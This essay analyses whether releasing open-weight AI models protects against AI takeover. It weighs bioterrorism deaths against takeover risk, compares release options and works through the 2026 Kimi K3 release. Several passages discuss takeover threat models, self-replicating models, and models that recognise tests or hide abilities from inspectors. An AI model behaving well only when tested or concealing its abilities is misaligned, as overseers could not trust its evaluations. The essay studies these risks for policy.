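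In most years there would be no extra deaths. The average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, which by Greenblatt's figure killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points or a deadlier disease. The estimate is therefore a rough order of magnitude, and Greenblatt stresses that it is very uncertain.

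The added danger depends heavily on how many people want to start a pandemic and are at least slightly competent. There may be very few of them, but one widely reported attempt could inspire others, as mass shootings have done in the United States. A commenter on the essay estimated that if epidemics and pandemics kill the same share of humanity as they did on average from 1900 to 2023, they cause about 2.36 million expected deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%.

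Greenblatt valued the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the everyday benefits of publishing such models would be that large. He would have considered their release harmful if it had no effect on bigger risks, but he thought it was probably beneficial overall because he expected it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

### How small a change in takeover risk would balance the deaths

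Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. He expected takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged over all possible outcomes. With a world population of 8.23 billion, that is about 1.65 billion expected deaths. A release would offset the 100,000 expected deaths from one year of extra bioterrorism if it cut these larger risks by a relative 0.006% (100,000/1,650,000,000 ≈ 0.00006). That would lower a 30% chance of takeover to about 29.998%.

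The required cut is larger for someone who is less worried about takeover or more worried about bioterrorism.

| Share of humanity expected to die from the larger risks | Cut needed to balance 100,000 deaths | Cut needed to balance 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 12% |

If the model remained dangerous for five years before better defences arrived, these figures would be five times as high. Even then, for someone who broadly shares Greenblatt's fears, a tiny reduction in takeover risk would be enough to justify a release.

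The same arithmetic applies if publication raises the larger risks. An increase of 0.006% would add as many expected deaths as the bioterrorism itself. So for anyone with fears like Greenblatt's, the decision to publish depends almost entirely on whether a release lowers or raises the risk of takeover. Unless that effect is extremely small, the estimate of 100,000 deaths could be ten times too high or too low without changing the answer.

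Nobody can measure a change of 0.006% in the risk of takeover, or even be sure of its direction. Suppose a release would change the larger risks by 0.1%, but the assessor is unsure whether it would raise or lower them. If the assessor is 53% confident that it would lower them, which is barely better than a coin toss, the expected reduction is 0.006% (0.53 × 0.1% − 0.47 × 0.1%). That would be enough to balance a year of deaths, and so to justify a policy expected to kill 100,000 people a year.

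This is a good reason to distrust the calculation as a rule for making decisions. People who profit from a release, or who simply like open models, could easily persuade themselves that they were 53% confident, and opponents could just as easily persuade themselves of a lower figure. The cause of the danger from pandemics is also much better understood than any effect a release might have on takeover. It seems reasonable to ask for evidence that would convince someone with no stake in the release before accepting deaths on this scale.

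Greenblatt was similarly cautious about acting on his conclusion and declined to campaign for releases, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He said a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he thought people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against releases at this level of ability, since they would be opposing something popular that was probably helping them.

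There are also ways to reduce the deaths without giving up the release. Greenblatt suggested that developers remove dangerous virology from the training data. He guessed this might cut the risk to a half or a third of its original level, although a determined person could later train the model on the missing material. Stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk from amateurs. Neither measure would make the model less useful for defending software or for most AI safety research.

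### A benefit that does not come from a balance of power

Greenblatt accepted that publishing dangerous models could reduce the risk of takeover, and supporters of the hedge might cite him for that, but his essay does not rely on the copies resisting anyone. He expected open models to help safety researchers outside the leading companies, who could fine-tune them, study versions without safeguards and examine their internal workings. He also expected open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do and how it might go wrong.

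The benefits of outside research and public awareness don't depend on most of the hedge's five claims being true. Researchers can learn from a model a year behind the leader, whether or not its owners would ever use it for defence. If the two models share a fault, that may even help, because researchers who find it in the open model will know what to look for in the leader's. Greenblatt thought public awareness would also reduce the risk of people using AI to stage a coup, and this wouldn't require anyone to win a contest between AI systems either.

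Greenblatt noted that releasing a model's weights would help outside safety researchers much less if the leading companies gave them better access to closed models. Researchers also tend to choose models they can afford to run, so publishing a very large model may help them less than publishing a small one.

He also thought that researchers outside the companies could use open models to advance AI in general, which would probably be bad on balance. A release that revealed important new training methods would be worse, unless the main competitors already knew them. More speculatively, open models might slow AI development by reducing the leading companies' revenue and therefore their investment. He gave no figures for any of these effects, so readers cannot check his judgement that the benefits outweigh the deaths.

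Anyone who also wants to include the balance of power would have to estimate it separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five claims hold for a particular release, in which case it would cut the larger risks by 1%. The expected cut is 0.1%, well above 0.006%. But if there is also a 20% chance that the release makes the race between developers closer and raises the same risks by 1%, the net effect is an increase of 0.1%. Both guesses are plausible but hard to test. The arguments about careless developers and lost time for safety work therefore matter as much to this calculation as any benefit from the copies.

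### Greenblatt's limits and the open models of late 2026

Greenblatt expected his verdict to change as models improved. He thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or once they could copy themselves, get resources and survive without human help (autonomous replication and adaptation). He also expected much greater danger once AI could speed up the development of new biological weapons, though he was less certain how this would affect the overall balance.

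By April 2026 he did not think the leading companies had reached the first of these points. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs ideas, computing power and data. He attributed perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to better algorithms. If AI sped up only that part, algorithms were improving about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as they would have without AI.

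The leading companies may well have passed the limit since then. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. METR's central estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

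Whether anyone can download a model this capable depends on how far behind the open models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from the beginning of September 2026 on Raschka's index of general ability. If the index is a good guide to research ability, the best open model is more capable than the July models that worried METR, and may already be past Greenblatt's limit. But *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. If that lag still holds, the best open model in December is comparable to the closed models of February to April, when Greenblatt thought the effect was below 1.5. These measurements support opposite answers, so an assessor would have to test the model on research tasks. If it did speed up research, laboratories and governments with plenty of computing power would benefit most.

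Open models have partly reached the other limit. Some can copy themselves in tests, but there is no evidence that they can last on the real internet. Greenblatt did not say how reliably a model would have to do this to count as capable, so people can disagree about whether the models now available have reached his limit.

The assumptions behind the estimate of 100,000 deaths have changed too. In April, Greenblatt thought the best models of the time, without safeguards, probably gave serious help to would-be bioterrorists with little expertise, though nobody knew how much. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores higher on general ability than the closed models on sale then. General ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

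If such models are already public, a new one that is no better at biology might add 2,000 expected deaths a year instead of 100,000. The break-even cut in takeover risk would then fall to about 0.0001%. The new release would probably also add less outside research and awareness, so the lower threshold does not make the release easier to justify. A model that was much better at biology could add more deaths than the first one.

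Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments were somewhat unlikely to keep publishing weights once models passed his limits, so he saw little need to campaign against publication. Moonshot AI and Amazon published large models in the last two months of 2026. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as close to the limits as Raschka's index suggests, Greenblatt's guess was too optimistic.

He said that a solution to misalignment might make him favour publishing even highly capable models. Copies in many hands would still offer some protection against people who used obedient AI to seize power. But an obedient model would also obey a bioterrorist who had downloaded it, so the danger of misuse would be as large as before.

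## How to release, when, and what else could serve the same end

Besides releasing a model now or keeping it closed for good, a developer can publish it later, publish a version without some of its knowledge, or give copies to a few chosen users. Governments and researchers can also seek the same protection against takeover by one system without any release. These options can be compared by how much of that protection each one keeps and how much danger it adds. The options that add the least danger usually leave somebody able to take the protection away.

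### A head start for defenders

People who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately and publish the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. Richard Ngo has proposed something similar for open-weight models. If they seemed likely to catch up with closed ones, he would require a period before a new model's weights came out in which people could build the model into their defences, perhaps through an API. He credits the idea to Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, but unlike Marks he wants the period to have a fixed length, because he expects red tape and special interests to drag out an open-ended process. Ideally, Ngo wanted open models to stay a year or two behind the frontier, which he took to be the usual lag when he wrote, but on hacking tests the lag is now a matter of months.

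Commey gives a formula for the chance that such a period works. The chosen defenders have to finish deploying the model before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Let *μ* be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the length of the period in years. The chance that defenders finish first is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

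The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the period never ended. The second is the chance that either side has finished by time *τ*.

In the paper's baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average, and *λ* is 0.95. The chance that defenders finish before attackers within a one-year period is then 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)), or about 70%. If defenders instead took two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers only three months (*λ* = 4), the chance would be 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 11%. Even with an unlimited period, it would be no higher than one in nine.

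| Length of the period | Chance at the baseline rates | Chance with slow defenders and fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| 2 years | 72% | 11% |

Recent delays have been near the top of this table. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company waited because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Its score on ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, had risen from 29 for GLM-5.2 to 105 with a two-hour limit. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access, and released the weights last. Two weeks is long enough to test a model, but few defenders could repair the flaws it finds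 in that time. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, a delay that would give defenders about a 66% chance at the baseline rates.

Making defenders faster helps more than making the period longer. If they finished twice as quickly, a six-month period would give them an 80% chance, up from 60%. Doubling the period to a year at the baseline speed would raise it only to 70%. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to speed up defenders by checking flaws found with AI and passing them to the people who can repair them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly repairs followed.

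The formula describes one typical defender. It leaves out faulty repairs, chosen defenders who leak the model, and defenders outside the chosen group. In Commey's baseline, the chosen group covers a little under half of what defenders could cover after a public release.

The period before publication is much less useful against a takeover. If the attacker is the leading developer's own system, it already has a model at least as good as the one being released, so defenders can only start catching up. Until publication, the publisher can also withdraw any access it has given defenders, and the model gets older. If a follower finishes a model four months behind the leader's, that model will be seven months behind at publication after a three-month period, and 16 months behind after a year. The shorter period may well be better for someone who wants publication as a hedge against takeover, even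 though it lowers the chance of beating ordinary attackers from 70% to 42%.

Commey would tie publication to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, because reaching a set date does not mean anyone is safer. This fits the evidence on slow repairs better than Ngo's fixed date does. But a developer that prefers to keep its model can always find another milestone to wait for, and one planning to seize power certainly would. Setting a latest date, with earlier publication if defenders are ready, would address both concerns. The developer could make its promise harder to break by giving a copy to an independent body with instructions to publish it, though that body would have to protect the copy from theft.

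### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test of how well models exploit flaws in real software. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

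The removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement in hacking (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more training, much of it in programming, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test. Most of the gain in hacking apparently came with the gain in general skill. A developer that wanted to remove the rest might have to publish a model that is much worse at programming.

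Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It succeeded on this test, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The cut kept K3.1 Pro from adding to the danger on this measure, but it did not reduce the existing danger, because someone who wants an open model for hacking can use V4.1-Flash.

Biology is more promising, because a model can be excellent at programming without knowing how to make a virus spread. In the 2025 "Deep Ignorance" experiments, researchers from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford removed material about biological hazards from the data before training, then tested whether hostile fine-tuning could restore the dangerous ability. Casper, one of the researchers, says in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that this was about ten times more resistant than earlier methods, which try to make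 a model safe after it has learned the material. Those methods usually fail within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. Tse and colleagues add that filtering did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks.

Casper calls the result a proof of concept. Nobody understands well which training texts produce which abilities, and it is hard to filter an enormous collection of texts without missing dangerous material or throwing out useful material. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance through a search engine. Filtering therefore protects better against an amateur who does not know what to look for than against a biologist who can give the model the relevant papers.

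Filtering also has to happen early. Moonshot could leave attack material out of the later training, but K3.1 Pro still inherited everything Kimi K3 had learned. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model, it may have to either train a new one or rely on weaker methods. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget.

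Researchers at AE Studio, a technology company, and Anthropic have worked on modular training, which could give developers that choice later. During training, the developer steers selected knowledge into separate parts of the model. It can then publish the model without those parts and keep the parts for its own use or for vetted users. If this works, one expensive training run could produce a version for the public and a fuller one for vaccine researchers. Tse and colleagues report that the approach has worked only at small scale so far.

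### Whether a stripped model still helps defenders

Removing virology costs the hedge very little. People who defend computer networks or look for faults in other AI systems do not need it.

Removing hacking knowledge sacrifices more useful ability, because defenders use the same knowledge as attackers. Hugging Face's staff needed a model that could read real attack commands and work out what they did. Someone repairing a program also has to understand how an attacker would exploit it. K3.1 Pro probably lost too little of this knowledge to matter much, and it still matched a leading closed model on simulated networks. But removing enough to stop criminals would probably make the model a poor defender too.

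Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it also widens the gap between the public and the developer, which can keep the full version. If the developer or its system attempts a takeover by hacking, defenders would most need the hacking knowledge that was removed. Modular training makes publication safer, but it also makes this gap easier to create. Content removal is therefore best used for dangerous knowledge that defenders against a takeover would not need.

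### Testing the version an attacker would make

Because anyone can fine-tune a published model, the developer has to test fine-tuned versions as well as the one it intends to publish. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for misuse in biology and hacking, then compared the results with other open and closed models.

In Zhang's summary of the biology results, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, did about as well as gpt-oss, but OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could still add some biological capability.

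Comparing gpt-oss with other open models is a better way to judge the added danger than comparing it with closed models, because a would-be attacker who uses a closed model faces safeguards and monitoring. The results of the open-model comparison were reassuring, though a single test can miss abilities that matter.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 would make such tests routine. Developers would estimate the most that a well-resourced person could do with the weights by fine-tuning the model or editing its parameters directly, and would give outside auditors full access. Each release would fall into one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone modifies the model, so the developer can publish. In the yellow zone, the developer should release in stages or restrict access, and in the red zone it should suspend the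 release.

The boundaries depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could absorb the harm. The same model could move from the yellow zone to the green zone once hospitals improve their security. Tse and colleagues set stricter limits for open models than for equally capable closed ones, because a developer cannot correct a mistake after releasing the weights.

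For someone worried about takeover, the framework has a serious gap because it leaves out how publication changes the risk of losing control of AI. The stated reason is a lack of substantial evidence that open weights make this risk worse than closed ones do, and the risk is to be added if the evidence changes. Models that copy themselves between machines in tests are at least a reason to look again, because a developer cannot switch off the copies. The framework also counts the spreading of power as a benefit of open weights without proposing a way to measure it. An assessor would have to add tests for both, such as how well the model spreads against active defenders and how often it fails on the same cases as the leading developer's model.

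The framework also recommends lighter testing for models well below the best closed models. This makes sense for assessing marginal risk but could mislead when closed models improve quickly. If closed models double in ability while an open one improves by half, the open one could get a lighter check because it has fallen further behind, even though it has become more dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to review how small increases add up over several releases.

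Even very thorough testing has a limit. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A good result is a reason to worry less about the dangers someone thought to test.

### Access without publication

Developers already give selected defenders access to unpublished models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This adds few uncontrolled agents, since the developer keeps the weights, and it can give defenders a better model than they could download. It may be more useful than publishing a weaker model against criminals, and perhaps against a takeover attempt by a different company's AI.

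Relying on a developer for access fails when the danger comes from that developer, which can cut off its users or quietly give them worse answers. Konwinski recalls in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade some responses to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company reversed it after researchers objected. The policy was not a takeover attempt, but a misaligned system or an ambitious executive could use the same power against defenders, who might not notice. Governments can intervene too. Asawa and Gonzalez mention in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that the US government was already restricting the deployment of Mythos-class models in June 2026.

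Commey describes two arrangements for organisations that respond to emergencies, such as power companies. In the first, a provider has an emergency mode that lifts its usual refusals for an identified responder, for one case, with secure records of what happened. This would have helped Hugging Face in July, but it still relies on the provider. In the second, the organisation runs an approved model on its own machines, and the public doesn't get a copy.

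The second arrangement keeps much more of the protection. A developer could give its best weights to, say, several governments, universities and banks, which could keep running them if the developer turned hostile. They would also have the computing power that most downloaders lack. The main danger is a leak, which would have the same result as publication. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 holders and 63% with 100. Twenty holders in different countries might therefore be a reasonable compromise, as long as they could keep their copies secure and would not all obey the same government.

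Casper also mentions that a developer could publish some of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own computers. Users could study and adapt the published layers, and the developer could still stop misuse. But the published layers are useless without the rest, so this protects against the developer no better than an API does.

Safety researchers often need deeper access than defenders, including to a model's internal workings. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest secure ways to give trusted researchers this access without letting them take a copy of the weights. They object that laboratories currently decide who gets access, what they may study and when it ends, and they want independent rules for this. With such rules, vetted access could make possible much of the outside research that Greenblatt expected from open models, and researchers could study the leader's system directly.

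### Public computing power and research

A release gives people a model but no chips, and publicly funded computing power addresses that weakness. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 copies against 200,000, no release could bring the leader's advantage below five to one. If public institutions owned enough chips to run another 100,000 copies of the same quality, the ratio would fall to about 3.3 to one. It would fall further if those chips were available for defence in an emergency.

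Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons with computing power on the scale of the leading laboratories, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Asawa and Gonzalez similarly want non-profit institutions that work at the frontier, train researchers and advise governments, though they do not think these institutions must publish every model. They note that the leading laboratories began with similar ambitions but added profit-making arms because of the cost of research. Permanent backing from government, industry and philanthropists is meant to prevent a repeat.

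Such an institution could train its own model, a more independent check on the leader's system than copies of the leader's weights. The institution would be useful against a misaligned system in a company or company leaders who wanted to seize power, but much less useful against a government that funded it and could replace its directors. Several countries could share the funding and put the machines in different places, which would make the institution harder to capture but slow its decisions.

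Money is the obvious difficulty. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest laboratories. He hopes scarcity will encourage better ideas. That may produce valuable safety research, but it is a weak reason to expect the commons to keep pace with a leader that is speeding up. If it did keep pace, it would add another competitor and might leave a careful leader less time for safety work. An institution that concentrated on checking and defending, and stayed somewhat behind, would avoid most of that problem.

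### Inspecting the leading laboratories

Outsiders can learn little about a developer's private models from the ones it publishes. Inspectors inside the company could examine the unreleased models that matter most for takeover. They could look for signs of misalignment and hidden loyalty to the company's leaders, and check who can give the systems orders and how the company is using its chips. Inspection might stop a takeover before it began, whereas copies of a published model would have to resist one already under way. Inspection adds almost no danger from uncontrolled agents, as long as the inspectors do not take copies of the weights.

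METR's investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI show that part of this is possible, but both relied on the company's cooperation, and Anthropic chose what to redact. Asawa and Gonzalez similarly criticise existing outside evaluations because the laboratories control what evaluators examine and how much the public learns. A company planning a coup would be the least likely to invite inspectors, so inspectors would need a legal right to enter.

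Inspection also shifts the public's trust to the inspectors, who would have to be competent and honest, and somebody would have to act on their warnings. Inspectors who reported only to one government would give no protection against that government, and might even help it find and take the best system. A capable misaligned model might also behave well whenever it recognised an inspection.

| Option | Protection against takeover that it keeps | Danger it adds | Who must be trusted |
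|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | All that the model can offer | The most | Everyone who downloads it |
| Publish after a fixed period | Most, but with an older model | Somewhat less | The developer, to publish on time |
| Publish without dangerous knowledge | Nearly all if the missing part is biology, less if it is hacking | Less, while the removal holds | The developer, to say what it removed |
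| Give weights to selected holders | A good deal against a company or its AI | Little unless a copy leaks | The holders |
| Give vetted users hosted access | Little once the developer or its AI is hostile | Little | The developer and its government |
| Fund public computing power and research | Some against a company or its AI | Little unless it joins the race | The funders |
| Inspect the laboratories | Possibly a great deal against a company or its AI | Very little | The inspectors and those they report to |

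Publication reaches people whom no developer, funder or government would have chosen, including those in small countries that fear a powerful state. The last four options cannot easily do the same. Even so, people who have the weights but few chips may still be unable to resist a takeover. None of the seven options does much to stop many competing systems from gradually pushing humans aside.

Inspection and vetted research access can begin now without any irreversible step, and neither prevents a later release. Both are more useful if someone outside already has chips and a capable model when the inspectors raise an alarm.

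### Waiting for the first visible harm

Governments could instead let developers publish until something goes wrong. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects roughly this and is content to wait. He argues that people resist even small sacrifices to prepare for a danger, but react strongly, often too strongly, once it has hurt someone. He therefore thinks those who worry about AI should save their political influence for dangers where acting after the first harm would be too late.

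He does not think hacking is one of them. If criminals used open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, he expects governments would ban such models long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about bioterrorism but makes a similar argument. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero. AI should make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an attack that killed two people would probably come first and cause a panic.

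The main weakness in this argument, which Alexander recognises, is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that nobody may try one between those two points. If AI takes a year to get from the first to the second, and attempts occur at random once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that none happens during that year (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61). If AI raises the rate to two attempts a year, the chance falls to 14% (e^(−2) ≈ 0.14). Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common, and thinks hacking would alarm people enough anyway. Neither is certain, and investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI.

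A ban after the first harm would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation, including the one that did the damage. Supporters of the hedge also have reason to dislike this plan, because if a careless release caused a disaster, a frightened government might forbid all later ones, leaving defenders with models that fell further behind every month. To avoid that, it could be worth giving defenders a few months' head start before each release.

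People may also draw the wrong lesson from the first visible harm, or draw several different ones. One of Alexander's examples of how people react to disasters is the Hugging Face break-in. Closed models carried out that attack and an open one helped the victim, so it supports publishing weights at least as much as restricting them.

Waiting for harm before acting fails if the first harm is a takeover. Alexander makes this exception himself, since he expects a hostile superintelligence to give no warning. If publication protects against takeover, defenders need the weights, the chips and some practice before there is any sign of an attack. Governments need to restrict publication just as early if it makes takeover more likely, either by speeding up the race or by giving a misaligned system helpers outside its developer's control.

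People who accept this still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for allowing powerful open models unless there is confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. It would accept compulsory outside tests before release, with the results going to government institutes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would allow a release only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable, and warn that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. The first rule is reasonable for a model no more dangerous than those already public. The second suits a model that would be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, since nobody can undo the release if its risks turn out to be unmanageable.

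Governments and developers can also agree on warning signs short of a disaster. Commey suggests that every release decision come with a list of events that would reopen it, such as a comparable foreign release, a sharp fall in running costs, or defenders failing to deploy the protection they promised. A list for takeover could include a model that keeps spreading in a test despite active defenders, or inspectors finding that a laboratory's system had hidden its abilities from them.

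## A worked case: the release of Kimi K3 in 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 was the strongest open-weight model at the time, and two governments tested its hacking ability before anyone could download it. That makes it a good test of the argument that publishing weights is a hedge against takeover. The release also set off a public dispute among American AI companies.

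### What Moonshot published

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot trained K3 to work at about four bits per parameter, so downloaders do not have to compress it themselves and lose quality. The files still take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), nearly three times the size of Amazon's Ergo at four bits.

Moonshot also released some of its methods. It announced a technical report on K3's training and three pieces of supporting software, including one that speeds up communication between chips, in a statement carried by Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*. Moonshot says its new techniques get about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing power as before. Anyone with a large data centre can adopt them, including the leading American AI developers.

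The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page lets anyone run, modify and resell the model free of charge, with two main conditions. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, so a ministry can run K3 for its own defence without asking Moonshot. But an organisation without suitable chips would probably rent K3 from a cloud company. A large cloud company needs an agreement with Moonshot to offer the model, while criminals can ignore the licence.

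Moonshot sold hosted access to everyone from the day of the announcement, so defenders got no head start over attackers. Even if it had reserved those 11 days for selected defenders, they would have had only about a 7% chance of finishing in time under Commey's formula at the baseline rates.

### What testers found

Moonshot AI concedes in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 ranked fourth in the world on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Some of Moonshot's own comparisons overstate K3's relative strength. For example, K3 scored 42 against Fable 5's 35 on a test of long programming jobs, but Fable 5 had fallen back to a substitute model on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot admits may have lowered its score.

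British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out. The first test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

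The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which only closed models had done in the institutes' earlier tests. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. If those rates are right and attempts are independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts with K3 for a 90% chance of success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), and two or three with the best closed models. K3's rate is a very rough estimate because it rests on one success in ten runs. The network also had no active defenders.

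K3's safeguards did not stop it from building attacks or carrying them out. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers cannot switch them off. The practical difference for a criminal choosing between K3 and a hosted American model was therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

Two other groups have tested K3. The security company Irregular ran its own copy, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, especially turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Anzen Research, a little-known group, looked for misaligned behaviour. Its results differed several-fold between two ways of setting up the model. K3 also almost always recognised that it was being tested, so good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence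 of how it behaves with real users.

### The five claims applied to K3

In the table, "shown" means a test or published document settles the question, and "likely" means the evidence favours the answer but doesn't settle it.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Was one developer far ahead of all the others? | Probably not | Likely |
| How far ahead were the leaders' unreleased models? | No reliable figure | Unknown |
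| Did K3 reduce the leader's lead over its nearest rival? | Probably not | Likely |
| Did K3 improve the best model everyone else could run? | Yes, more in programming than in hacking | Shown |
| Who can run K3? | Organisations that can pay for many data-centre chips | Shown |
| Does K3 share the faults of the leaders' systems? | No direct evidence | Unknown |
| Have defenders used K3 against real attacks? | No reliable evidence either way | Unknown |
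| Have people misused K3, or lost control of agents built on it? | No reliable evidence either way | Unknown |

The first claim concerns one system far ahead of all others. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models of similar ability, so neither seems to have been in that position. But both also had models that the public could not use. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had an internal research model that, by Commey's account of the company's investigation, was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion. The government could also influence who got access to models, and OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). K3 was therefore at least as far behind the leading models as it was behind the best public ones.

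On the second claim, K3 had little or no effect on the leader's margin over its nearest rival, because each of the two leading companies already had a better model overall. For everyone else, the improvement varied by skill. The next table compares K3 with GLM-5.2 and the best closed models on the same tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | K3 | Best closed | Share of the gap K3 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
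| Programming (DeepSWE) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 79% |
| Professional work (GDPval-AA rating) | 1,510 | 1,686 | 1,747 | 74% |
| Simulated network attack (average step reached) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 | 34% |

These shares are rough, since the last steps of an attack may be harder than the first. Still, judging K3 by its programming scores alone would have greatly overstated how close it was to the leaders at hacking. K3 did better at AI research, a skill that could widen a leader's advantage. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well models can train other models, it scored 36.6, between GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.6 and Fable 5's 41.4.

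The improvement in hacking probably did not last long. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out 32 days after K3's, was good at building complete attacks on software, which K3 never managed on ExploitBench. By November, Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro, having left cyberattack material out of its additional training.

### Who can run K3

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of widely used software for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight comparable chips from AMD. On Nvidia's slightly older B200, K3 needs at least 16. Commey notes that Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips. Older hardware can also work. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $64 an hour.

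At that price, a year of continuous use costs about $560,000, which a bank could afford and a small hospital probably could not. The hospital could investigate a break-in with three days of use for about $4,600, if it had prepared in advance and could find the chips.

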